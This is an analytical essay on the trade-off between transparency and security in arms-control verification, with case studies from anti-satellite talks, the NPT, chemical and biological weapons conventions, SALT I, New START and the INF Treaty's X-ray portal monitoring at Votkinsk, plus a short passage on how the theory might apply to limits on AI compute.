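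In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Verification might require letting Soviet inspectors examine American space systems, which could reveal sensitive information and harm civilian uses of space. Reagan (1984) put the sensitive details of both countries' space activities in a separate classified version of the report.

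The Reagan administration had another reason to avoid a ban on anti-satellite weapons, which was that it wanted one. In a text on the Federation of American Scientists website, Reagan said he was personally committed to an American anti-satellite weapon, to counter Soviet satellites that could guide attacks on US forces. A March 1986 statement published by the Reagan Library described the American programme as the only one close to deployment that could offset a Soviet monopoly. War on the Rocks describes a long-standing split among US policymakers during the Cold War, with some wanting to keep space safe for reconnaissance and others wanting to be able to shoot down Soviet satellites. In a letter to Representative Dante Fascell, now in the CIA's online reading room, the administration cited "significant substantive differences" in the earlier talks as well as doubts about verification. Its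 concern for American secrets may have been sincere, but it also helped justify continuing a weapon programme the administration wanted.

The 1978–79 talks are better evidence that the technology itself was an obstacle, because Carter's government did want a ban. But the dispute then was mostly about distinguishability, or how to tell a spacecraft from a weapon. The clearest statement that inspections would expose too much is in the 1984 report, which came from an administration that was building its own anti-satellite weapon.

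Space systems have since become more widely used. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) notes that SpaceX operates thousands of satellites, and that Ukrainian soldiers use satellite internet to direct artillery fire and fly drones. Russia is reportedly experimenting with a nuclear-armed satellite. Placing one in orbit would violate the 1967 treaty, which still relies on each country's own intelligence.

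### Civil nuclear plants

Peaceful nuclear technology is also hard to tell from military nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs, and a weapons programme can look civilian until its final stage. By 1955, US officials expected that inspectors would need complete access to civil plants. Yet many states accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but could still enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check that these activities were peaceful. A senior US official explained in 1967 that other countries could often locate nuclear facilities on their own but usually needed inspections to know what went on inside.

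Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else, partly for safety. An inspector at a reactor learns how close the country is to being able to build a bomb, and perhaps how to attack its nuclear plants, but almost nothing about its tanks, aircraft or conventional bases.

West Germany is Coe and Vaynman's main example. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets from Western nuclear firms, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if inspections confirmed that West Germany was not building a bomb. Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model leaves out this kind of benefit.

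The evidence about German fears is limited because it comes from a US State Department memorandum on why West Germany opposed the treaty. The memorandum records no German concern about wider military risks, but it is an American summary and may have left some concerns out. West Germany also relied on its ally the United States for defence, and the superpowers were pressing states without nuclear weapons to join the treaty, so it might have accepted the inspections even if they had harmed its security more.

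Inspection procedures could also limit what inspectors learned. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, sent the White House a plan for monitoring centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium. As Vaynman and Volpe describe it, inspectors would have permanent access to the perimeter of the process buildings and would measure the electricity and uranium going in and the enriched and leftover uranium coming out. These measurements could reveal a diversion of uranium without showing how the centrifuges worked. President Johnson also tried to calm the fear of industrial espionage by offering to open America's own civil nuclear plants to the IAEA. This would not have protected anyone's secrets, but it would have exposed American firms to the same risk as their competitors.

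Later rules kept inspectors close to nuclear sites. After the exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the Additional Protocol of 1997 gave them stronger tools for finding hidden nuclear work, but did not let them make spot checks of conventional military bases. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that a host can accept close inspection within an isolated industry, but it doesn't show what the host would lose if inspectors had to search elsewhere for a secret bomb factory.

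### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons are niche weapons based on widely used technology. The armed forces confined them to specialised units, while the chemical industry, and later biotechnology, spread through the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe score the two technologies identically for the period when states negotiated the main treaties, yet they put chemicals in the niche group and biotechnology in the dead zone. They justify this by looking at whose concerns mattered more in each negotiation. In their reading, the military saw few risks in chemical inspections and governments won over the chemical industry, but the biotechnology industry had more valuable secrets and fought inspections harder.

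States began negotiating a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1980, and the United States insisted on mandatory on-site inspections. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. The negotiators then turned to the thousands of civilian plants that might produce the weapons, where firms wanted to protect their trade secrets. Many of these firms already had to admit safety and environmental inspectors from their own governments. The industry was also mature by then and had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor. The industry helped write the inspection procedures, and states opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in 1993.

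A 1984 dispute inside the US government, which Coe and Vaynman document, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military saw few risks. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to propose "unimpeded" inspections of all military and government-owned facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected. They argued that any state could then get into sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons just by lodging a complaint, and that the United States should not propose a rule it could not accept itself.

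In this dispute, the narrow military role of chemical weapons did not protect other secrets, because a state could hide nerve agent at almost any base. Inspectors looking for it might need to enter sites that had no chemical weapons. A niche technology limits what inspectors see only if they are confined to the sites where it is normally kept. The final convention addressed this problem through managed access, which let hosts lock up documents and cover sensitive equipment.

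The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons without providing for inspections. Its negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would have found on-site inspection too intrusive to accept. The United States had decided that the weapons had little military value and that it would end its own programme, so it did not press for inspections. The Soviet Union went on to build a large secret programme. Later attempts to add inspections failed, partly because equipment suitable for making the weapons had spread so widely that only very intrusive checks would have worked.

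Vaynman and Volpe describe this as moderate support for their theory, but the timing is a problem. They date the sharp growth in civilian biotechnology to 1973, when scientists learned to modify living organisms, and the first genetically engineered drug won approval in 1982. The negotiations ran from 1968 to 1971, when biotechnology was still largely a niche industry, so under their theory we would expect intrusive inspections. The industry's growth is a better explanation for the later failure to strengthen the treaty.

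Even for the later period, trade secrets may not have been the main obstacle. The United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, although it had learned of the Soviet programme. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, it did so mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological attack. An enemy who knew which agents the defences covered could choose a different one. Military biotechnology was a small and isolated field, so its integration score was low, but inspectors would have had a direct view of the most important secrets. Like the reconnaissance satellites of the 1960s, this case suggests that integration measures how much else an inspection might expose, but is a poor guide to how sensitive the inspected activity is.

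### How much weight the comparison can bear

The study's main strength is its coverage. Researchers who select a few famous treaties can easily find a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere, and Vaynman and Volpe reduce that risk by including every weapon technology that meets their inclusion criteria. They also published their code book and case histories, so readers can find the problems with the biotechnology case.

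Still, the same team scored each technology and then judged whether its history fitted the theory. The scores are only high or low, and many cases could have been scored either way. The predictions are also loose enough to fit very different outcomes. Indistinguishable niche technologies should lead to agreements with a narrow scope and intrusive inspections, but Vaynman and Volpe also count the 1925 Geneva Protocol as strong support, though it banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and provided for no inspections. They treat the failure to limit rockets in the 1960s as consistent with the same prediction. Three of the four groups contain only two to six episodes each, so moving one or two cases would change the overall pattern.

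Other causes are hard to rule out. Vaynman and Volpe think SALT I succeeded where a proposed missile freeze had failed mainly because military rockets had become easier to tell from space launchers, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened at about the same time. The data set also combines agreements between rivals with export controls and limits imposed on defeated countries, though states had quite different reasons to accept each.

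### What the study implies for AI

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. The selection rules exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that only support weapons or help produce them. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give quick scores to a dozen of the excluded technologies. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone, but they did no case study of either and did not score AI chips separately. They excluded these technologies partly because states had never seriously considered limiting them and had little to gain from doing so, so including them would have made the theory look better than it is. The lack of past agreements on computer chips is therefore weak evidence that states could not reach one if they wanted to.

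Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from the outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. States will refuse this because the same algorithms may be used in other weapons and in valuable commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to limit how others use AI than what they build, although a violation would then be discovered only after it had done harm.

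This forecast applies the theory to a new case and does not test it. Five dead-zone episodes, one of which produced a treaty, are also weak support for the word "insurmountable". The forecast further assumes that an agreement would have to separate military AI from civilian AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided a similar problem because inspectors could track nuclear material without judging what every scientist intended. If an agreement capped the compute used to train any AI system, whatever its purpose, inspectors would likewise have to measure the size of a training run instead of its military value. That could make violations easier to detect, but inspectors might still have to enter data centres that serve many other military and commercial users.

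## Government archives: how existing openness changed what states would accept

Existing openness, meaning how much outsiders already know about a state before any agreement, should ease the trade-off in two ways. A rival that can already see the weapon being limited needs less access to check on it, and may need none. If inspections are still necessary, they will reveal less that the rival didn't already know.

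Both effects fit into the bargaining model. In the worked example, no closed deal was possible because A's satellites and spies had only a 0.2 chance of catching B, and deterring B took about 0.50. If satellites and spies reach 0.50 on their own, the two states need no inspectors. A smaller improvement also helps. With the steepest slope in the example, $s=8$, no amount of inspection could support a deal, because inspectors had to add 0.3 to the chance of detection, which was enough to raise A's conflict value from 5 to its maximum of 6.9. If unilateral detection rises to 0.4 and nothing else changes, inspectors have to add only 0.1, which raises A's conflict value to $5 + 8 \times 0.1 = 5.8$. Any total detection level from about 0.50 to 0.59 then supports a deal. Knowing more about the rest of B's forces also lowers $s$, because A learns less from each visit.

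A state can share information about the weapon an agreement limits while keeping everything related to it secret. Between the world wars, anyone could find out about Britain's battleships, but the state of its military stores was secret.

### Visible ships and hidden stocks

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships but did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use British Cabinet papers to show why nobody thought inspectors necessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, was confident it would soon hear of one. French officials agreed that a country could hardly start building a warship without the world knowing. Spies would miss a small excess of tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this mattered little because a large excess would be obvious.

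Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. Conscription gave a country trained men it could call up at short notice, and a factory making commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Governments knew that inspection could deal with this, because Allied inspectors had supervised disarmament in Germany after 1919. As the Allies withdrew the inspectors in the 1920s, British officials worried that they would no longer know whether Germany was complying. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement on air or ground forces.

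Britain refused inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty told the Cabinet that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The Cabinet papers show particular concern about what France would conclude. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and inspectors who saw how low the stocks were would have reason to doubt that promise.

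Britain had promised to protect France and stood to lose its credibility. This harm differs from the one in the bargaining model, where the observer uses what it learns against the host. American officials had the more usual worry that the Japanese might find out too much about American defences in the Philippines, so they thought inspections would harm the United States more than they helped it.

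Another possible explanation for the pattern is that states agreed to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference transcripts or in internal British and American papers. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

The contrast between ships and other forces is only moderate evidence that visibility made the difference, because battleships were also much easier to tell from civilian ships than bombers were from airliners. The British refusal is better evidence about the secrets inspection would reveal, because the papers name the secret and explain that its value depended on other countries not knowing it. The navy was not a neutral judge of how much harm revealing its own shortages would do, but it was writing for the Cabinet, not for the public or foreign negotiators.

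### What the CIA expected each side to learn

In 1951 American intelligence analysts tried to predict who would gain more from inspections. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* assessed a plan in which the United States and the Soviet Union would count all their forces and weapons, including atomic ones, and check each other's figures in phases, as the first step towards an international system of arms limits.

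The Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it. The analysts therefore thought the United States could learn more of value in the early phases, which would cover the least sensitive information. Later phases were more dangerous, because they would bring Soviet inspectors closer to the technology in which the United States was ahead. The CIA wanted to exclude sensitive research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons altogether. Inspectors would check numbers, types and sizes, but generally not technical specifications or performance. The agency accepted that this would also reduce what American inspectors learned about the Soviet Union.

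The analysts also expected each side to pick up "collateral" information, meaning facts that no phase of the census directly covered. Coe and Vaynman report that the analysts' examples included economic conditions, the quality of weapons, standards of training and how well each side maintained its equipment. The analysts expected the United States to gain more of this information, because so little was known about life inside the closed Soviet system. They expected the Soviet Union to gain more on atomic research, because it had little intelligence on American work there and detailed inspection would allow it to "gain heavily".

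The analysts judged American openness separately for each subject. They expected Soviet inspectors to learn little where American life was already public and a great deal where the work was secret. They also expected the trade-off to worsen as inspections went deeper.

Their estimate was only a forecast, and it reflected deep distrust. Its first conclusion was that the Soviet Union would enter any such agreement in bad faith. They also doubted that anyone could keep the phases separate in practice, so even the early American advantage was theoretical.

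### Soviet refusals

If the CIA was right about the early phases, the Soviet government had good reason to refuse them. In 1955 it rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let each country's aircraft fly over the other, and said the flights would be used for spying. In 1957 it rejected proposals to ban nuclear tests and to end the production of fissile material, both of which included inspections. In later talks on a test ban, Soviet negotiators accepted that seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. But they insisted that inspections be voluntary, saying mandatory ones would amount to espionage. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

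The Soviet government described the trade-off in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations. Inspectors would need access to military sites before disarmament was complete, and other states could meanwhile use the information against the host. The proposal therefore tied the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament.

Coe and Vaynman argue that these refusals came from a calculation about security rather than from habit or ideology. In the same year, 1959, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections under the Antarctic Treaty, which did not bring inspectors near its military sites at home. During the missile talks of the mid-1960s, it even proposed inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them.

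The Soviet Union's exact motives are harder to establish. According to a top secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, it mainly feared that access to its territory might show the United States where to aim a strike against Soviet weapons. The paper also mentioned a fundamental Soviet objection to any outside authority on Soviet soil. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that Soviet leaders expected that openness to Western audiences would make Soviet citizens doubt their own system. If so, an inspection could have harmed the government even if the United States had learned nothing of military use.

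Outsiders also knew more about the Soviet Union than its secrecy suggested. On 14 January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his armed forces had 3,623,000 personnel. In the State Department's *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR*, an intelligence estimate from that year, American analysts compared the figure with the evidence they already had and concluded that it was substantially correct. The announcement therefore revealed little to them, although they could not learn where Soviet missiles were from a personnel total. How open a state already is depends on what its rivals have found out as well as on what its government publishes.

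American files probably understate how much the United States wanted to hide. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad for doing so. Officials who expected a refusal also had little reason to work out how much the inspections would harm American security. An American offer of inspections is therefore weak evidence that the United States had little to lose from them.

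### The missile freeze of 1964 and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspections. The talks failed. By 1972 several things had changed, and the two countries signed SALT I, which limited some of the same forces without any inspections.

| | Freeze proposals, 1964 | SALT I, 1972 |
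|---|---|---|
| What the limits covered | Missiles, bombers and missile defences | Missile silos and submarines |
| How the United States wanted to check | Extensive on-site inspections | Satellites and other unilateral monitoring |
| Soviet military and space rockets | Shared boosters and launch sites | Visibly different designs and launch sites |
| Balance of forces | Soviet Union behind | Roughly equal |

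Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to better satellite surveillance, which let the United States see enough of the Soviet forces to stop asking for inspectors. Their best evidence is that the negotiators moved the limits from missiles to silos and submarines, because satellites could reliably detect launchers but not the missiles themselves.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that better satellites had little to do with how the United States became able to tell Soviet space rockets from military missiles. They point out that it already had reconnaissance satellites in 1964, and that American intelligence had identified the main sites of the Soviet space programme by 1962. It was hard to tell what the rockets were for because the military and space programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger to carry heavier loads and still flew from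 well-known sites, while the military was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily tell the two apart, which they attributed to the different designs and facilities.

Vaynman and Volpe are right that the arrival of satellites cannot by itself explain why a deal failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972. But observers could tell from a silo that a rocket was military only if they could see the silo, which in the Soviet Union mostly required a satellite, so the two explanations are more compatible than they look. American officials in 1964 also feared that checking a ban on re-entry vehicles would expose the characteristics of American warheads and of the devices that helped those warheads get past missile defences. That problem would have remained even if space rockets had looked nothing like missiles.

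The balance of forces is a third possible cause. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind, which gave it enough reason to refuse under any inspection rules. This explanation works less well for the United States, which would have kept its lead. American officials still decided that inspections of the relevant factories were not in the national interest, and that they could not judge Soviet compliance without more observation. One senior official said later that the inspections had been no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians.

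The comparison is good evidence that lack of information was an obstacle on the American side, and that it mattered less by 1972. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from satellites and how much from the rockets. Either way, the United States could learn more without Soviet consent, and it stopped asking for access. But the resulting treaty limited only what both sides could count from outside. The United States asked for inspectors again in the later talks on intermediate-range missiles, because mobile missiles were smaller and could move at night.

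### How satellites turn locations into open secrets

The Soviet Union rejected the Open Skies proposal in 1955, but it became a treaty in 1992. By then, satellites had been photographing Soviet territory for three decades, so aircraft had less left to reveal. This fits the idea that existing openness makes inspection safer, though the end of the Cold War would also have made the flights easier to accept.

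Flights under the Open Skies Treaty remained useful even when states had satellites. Egel and Vaynman argue that the treaty gave the United States information about Russian forces that it has lacked since the first Trump administration withdrew. They call this information critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. A government can also show treaty photographs to allies and adversaries without revealing anything about its own spy satellites.

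For a long time, those satellites were useful partly because they were secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes American fears in 1979 that the Soviet Union had obtained details of US reconnaissance satellites and would learn how to hide from them. Members of Congress asked whether the United States could still verify SALT II. A state's ability to monitor another therefore depends partly on whether the other state knows what it can detect.

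Commercial satellites have made much of this imagery public. In 2020 Planet Labs began selling images with 50-centimetre resolution. By April 2021 there were nearly 1,000 working nanosatellites, which weigh between 1 and 10 kilograms, and companies and universities owned about 80 per cent of them. Some commercial satellites also carry infrared sensors that work at night.

Because of commercial imagery, the location of a base, and even some details of what is deployed there, may no longer be secret. A host that once refused to list its bases for inspectors might now lose little by listing them. States can also use commercial images to accuse a rival of cheating without exposing their own intelligence methods, as they could with photographs from Open Skies flights.

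The trade-off is milder here because the host has already suffered the loss. More satellites therefore make an agreement safer compared with no agreement, but they may leave the host less secure than before.

Commercial satellites also miss much of what inspectors often need to see, such as the inside of a factory or a missile's nose cone. Governments can also design decoys to fool the satellites, because anyone can find out what they record. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* still predicts that small satellites will make agreements more likely overall, mostly because states would need less help from each other to verify compliance.

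### Why open societies also refuse inspections

Democracies are often uneasy about inspection, which is surprising if openness makes it safer. Britain in 1932 and the United States in 1964 both had a free press and an elected legislature. The United States later fought to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its sites and objected to intrusive inspections for chemical and biological weapons.

An open society can still have a closed security establishment, which helps explain these refusals. Coe and Vaynman's hypothetical open state has both a free press and harmless civilian sites to inspect, but real democracies often have only the free press. News reports and congressional hearings do help a rival check compliance, as *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War policy paper from the Heritage Foundation, argued. Heritage favoured strict verification of Soviet promises, so it had a reason to stress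 how easily the Soviets could check American ones. But the Soviets would not have learned from the press how American warheads got past missile defences, the kind of secret officials wanted to protect in 1964.

This distinction may explain too much, because if every refusal by a democracy counts as proof that its security establishment is closed, no refusal could count against the theory. A fair test needs a measure, made before the negotiations, of what the rival already knew about the things inspectors would see. The CIA's 1951 estimate comes close to this for the United States, because its analysts tried to judge what the Soviet Union knew about particular fields before any inspector had arrived.

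The theory also predicts, more broadly, that two rivals which are both open should reach more agreements than other pairs. Coe and Vaynman leave tests of the factors that ease the trade-off to future work. A statistical test of this prediction would be difficult. Few pairs of open societies are serious military rivals, and those that are may trust each other enough not to need a treaty. Researchers would have to count failed negotiations as well as successful ones, so a list of signed agreements, such as the 31 that Wan and colleagues scored, would not be enough. Finally, the usual indices of democracy measure the openness of a society but not of its armed forces.

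### Opacity as protection for a smaller arsenal

A state with few weapons may depend on secrecy more than a state with many. Suppose an attacker can destroy every launcher it can find, and an agreement raises the share it can find from 50 to 90 per cent. A country with 400 launchers would still have 40 left after an attack, but a country with 40 would have only 4. Even declaring the total number of launchers could help the attacker, because the attacker would then know when it had found them all.

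Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Chinese leaders consider it common sense that openness about their present and future nuclear forces would help the United States and its allies target those forces. They seem to see American precision weapons, missile defences and cyber capabilities as parts of an attempt to take away China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also seem to fear that the United States would refuse to accept anything like equality, and that a new administration might abandon whatever its predecessor had signed.

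This is an American scholar's account, and China's official explanation is somewhat different. On 5 February 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being because its forces were nowhere near the level of American and Russian forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes this statement and also notes that China suspended talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Having a smaller arsenal is a reason to refuse limits as well as inspections, so the statement does not show how much secrecy matters to China's decision.

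One possible reply to the Chinese argument is that satellites can already find fixed silos, so secrecy mainly protects mobile launchers and submarines at sea, and an agreement could leave their positions out. Another is that China's forces are growing quickly, and the larger they become, the less China needs to hide their exact number. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, they could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2035. Perkovich says the growth is partly meant to make the forces more likely to survive an attack.

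Secrecy can also provoke the threat it is meant to guard against. Perkovich expects the three powers to plan for the worst case when nothing restrains them. If American planners overestimate China's forces, they may build more of the weapons that China fears. Perkovich cites the Chinese nuclear expert Zhao Tong, who thinks that China has not recognised the negative effects of its approach and has no realistic strategy for reassuring Washington. A government that expects the United States to build these weapons anyway will find this argument less convincing.

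Perkovich proposes changing what the observer could do with the information. The United States would openly accept that China can retaliate, and would stop trying to build forces that could greatly limit the damage from retaliation. In the bargaining model, this would lower what A gains from seeing more of B. Zhao thinks Washington is reluctant even to say this, partly because it would alarm Japan, Taiwan and other American partners. China also could not be sure that the next president would keep to the policy, so it might still want to hide its launchers.

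The Chinese case resembles the British one of 1932 because a state with weaker forces has more to lose when others see them clearly. But Britain feared that France would stop trusting its promises, while China fears an attack on its weapons. Declaring totals without locations would probably be safer for China than showing where its launchers are, but it might have been worse for Britain, because the totals themselves were embarrassing.

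### What the end of New START took away

New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and a data exchange every six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty also required each side to share telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight) for up to five tests a year.

The two sides had stopped exchanging most of this information long before the treaty expired. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, records that the United States had found Russia in breach since 2022 because it would not allow inspections. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States withheld its own in return. When the treaty expired, the two sides lost the legal limits and the prospect of restarting inspections, but the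 information they held was already about three years old.

In the years in between, the State Department had to rely on unilateral monitoring. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it could still judge that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on any large scale, but it was less precise about the number of warheads. In its report for 2024, the department judged that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of it.

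This vagueness is expected, because a satellite can count silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. Inspectors used to check the number of warheads. That number matters more now that neither side has to keep to a limit. About half of the 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead each but could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. Loading the extra warheads would take time and might attract attention, but the silos would look the same afterwards.

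Silos and bases do not move, so much of what the two countries learned under the treaty is still true. Their knowledge of warhead numbers and new missiles will go out of date faster. An inspector who arrives after a long gap has more to discover, so the trade-off between transparency and security could be more severe for the next treaty than it was for this one. Existing openness comes partly from earlier agreements and can decline when they end.

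Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without any verification. President Trump at first called this a good idea but did not take it up, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports. He said he wanted talks that also included China. The Federation considers inspections implausible in the near future and points to a proposal for doing without them, written by one of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University. States would use their own and commercial satellites to count each other's fixed and mobile missile launchers and to track heavy bombers. Negotiators took a similar approach in 1972, when they placed limits on things that satellites could count. The proposal would still leave the number of warheads on each missile uncertain. China might also find it hard to accept, since its mobile launchers are safest when nobody can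 find them.

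## The INF Treaty: banned and permitted missiles built in one factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States declared 846 missiles for destruction and the Soviet Union 1,846. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), the treaty was the first American treaty to allow US inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors in the United States. It is also the best-documented case of co-location. The Soviet Union had built one of the banned missiles in the same factory as a missile it was allowed to keep.

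### Inspection anywhere, at any time

The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and could reach targets across Europe. The American Pershing II could hit Moscow after a very short flight. Satellites could keep track of the silos that SALT I had limited, but not of these missiles, because they were mobile. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to confirm that the Soviet Union had destroyed its missiles and was not building more.

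In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors into almost any missile-related site at any time. Inspectors could have learned how many permitted missiles Soviet factories were producing, and much about how those missiles worked. According to a later history that Coe and Vaynman quote, Soviet officials thought the inspectors would discover the "strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons".

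The same rules would have applied to the United States and its allies. Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, advanced radar and the industrial processes behind American weapons. Critics in Washington called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect even the plant that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all, and the United States eventually rejected its own proposal. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that the closer a government tried to get to complete certainty about the other side, the more it had to risk secrets unrelated to the treaty.

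Coe and Vaynman conclude that the first round failed because both governments thought inspections would cause too great a loss of security. Most of their evidence that the American government thought this dates from 1987 and 1988. Jack Mendelson, an expert they quote, wrote that the administration was slow to see the drawbacks, and that the press began to report an intense internal debate only when an agreement looked imminent. American officials may have given little thought to what their proposal would expose until the Soviet Union seemed likely to accept it. The talks also broke off in late 1983, just as the United States began deploying its new missiles in Western Europe, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to leave that was unrelated to inspections.

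### Two missiles that looked alike

The factory was the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of about 100,000 people near the Ural Mountains. It had assembled three of the banned missile types, including the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The main difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25.

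American officials worried that the Soviet Union might ship an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. Inspectors could have ruled this out by opening every canister, but that would have given them a close look at each new intercontinental missile, many of which would be aimed at the United States. Neither country would have accepted such inspections at its own plants. Coe and Vaynman describe the problem as a potential deal-breaker.

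The negotiators agreed to keep the inspectors outside the factory. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at the gates of one plant in the other country, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could also patrol the fence. This was practical at Votkinsk because finished missiles were large and had to leave by the one rail line or the one road through the main gate. Only vehicles at least 14 metres long needed a closer check.

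The Americans could also choose a missile eight times a year and have the end of its canister opened. These openings were a useful deterrent but a weak check by themselves. If the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was a hidden SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The Americans wanted to X-ray every canister so that none went unchecked.

### What the X-ray was allowed to show

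The machine, called CargoScan, was an industrial X-ray system big enough for a railcar. The two governments set the rules for it in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989. A cable pulled the railcar past a narrow beam, and the inspectors switched it on only while the missile's second stage was passing. The image could cover the 3.07 metres of an SS-25 second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other.

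The rules also hid the middle of the missile, including most of its interior. The inspectors received only two image strips, one along the top of the canister and one along the bottom, each ending 69.5 centimetres from the missile's centre line. The strips showed the edges of the second stage and the points where its casing began to curve inwards at each end, from which the inspectors could work out its length and diameter. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles came to about 28 pixels, which was enough to tell them apart.

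Soviet staff could check that the Americans kept to these limits. They marked the railcar to show where the beam had to turn on and off, and they could shield the parts of the missile that were off limits. They also attached radiation detectors to the car's exterior, both within and beyond the permitted area, and both sides read them after each scan. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while Soviet staff watched, and then scan again. Vaynman uses the term "demonstrable control" for this ability to limit what a tool collects and prove the limit to the host.

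The SS-20 and SS-25 were also hard to tell apart at military bases, where American inspectors might find a canister that the Soviets said held an SS-25. The inspectors used neutron detectors there, because the two missiles' warheads gave off neutrons in different patterns. The two sides first took reference measurements from two missiles of each type. The inspectors accepted that a canister did not hold an SS-20 if every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 reference. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister.

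Soviet inspectors had a matching site at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, and every one that left was subject to monitoring. Under the 1989 rules, the Soviets could look directly at any missile stage above a certain size and measure it, but they had no X-ray machine at Magna. The United States seems to have preferred this to an X-ray. The outside of a rocket motor may reveal less than an image of its inside, so direct inspection may have been safer for this plant even though it looked more intrusive.

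### The dispute of March 1990

The American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk in July 1988, but they worked without the X-ray machine for more than a year and a half. They relied on measuring canisters by hand and opening eight a year. The US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until the machine was in use, but it carried out the treaty anyway.

American experts declared CargoScan ready in January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the inspectors scan it. The Americans kept the car under constant watch in a building inside their compound. On 9 March the Soviets said they were taking the car away and that more would leave without a scan. The American commander, Roy Peterson,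 invoked the right to have the canister opened. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

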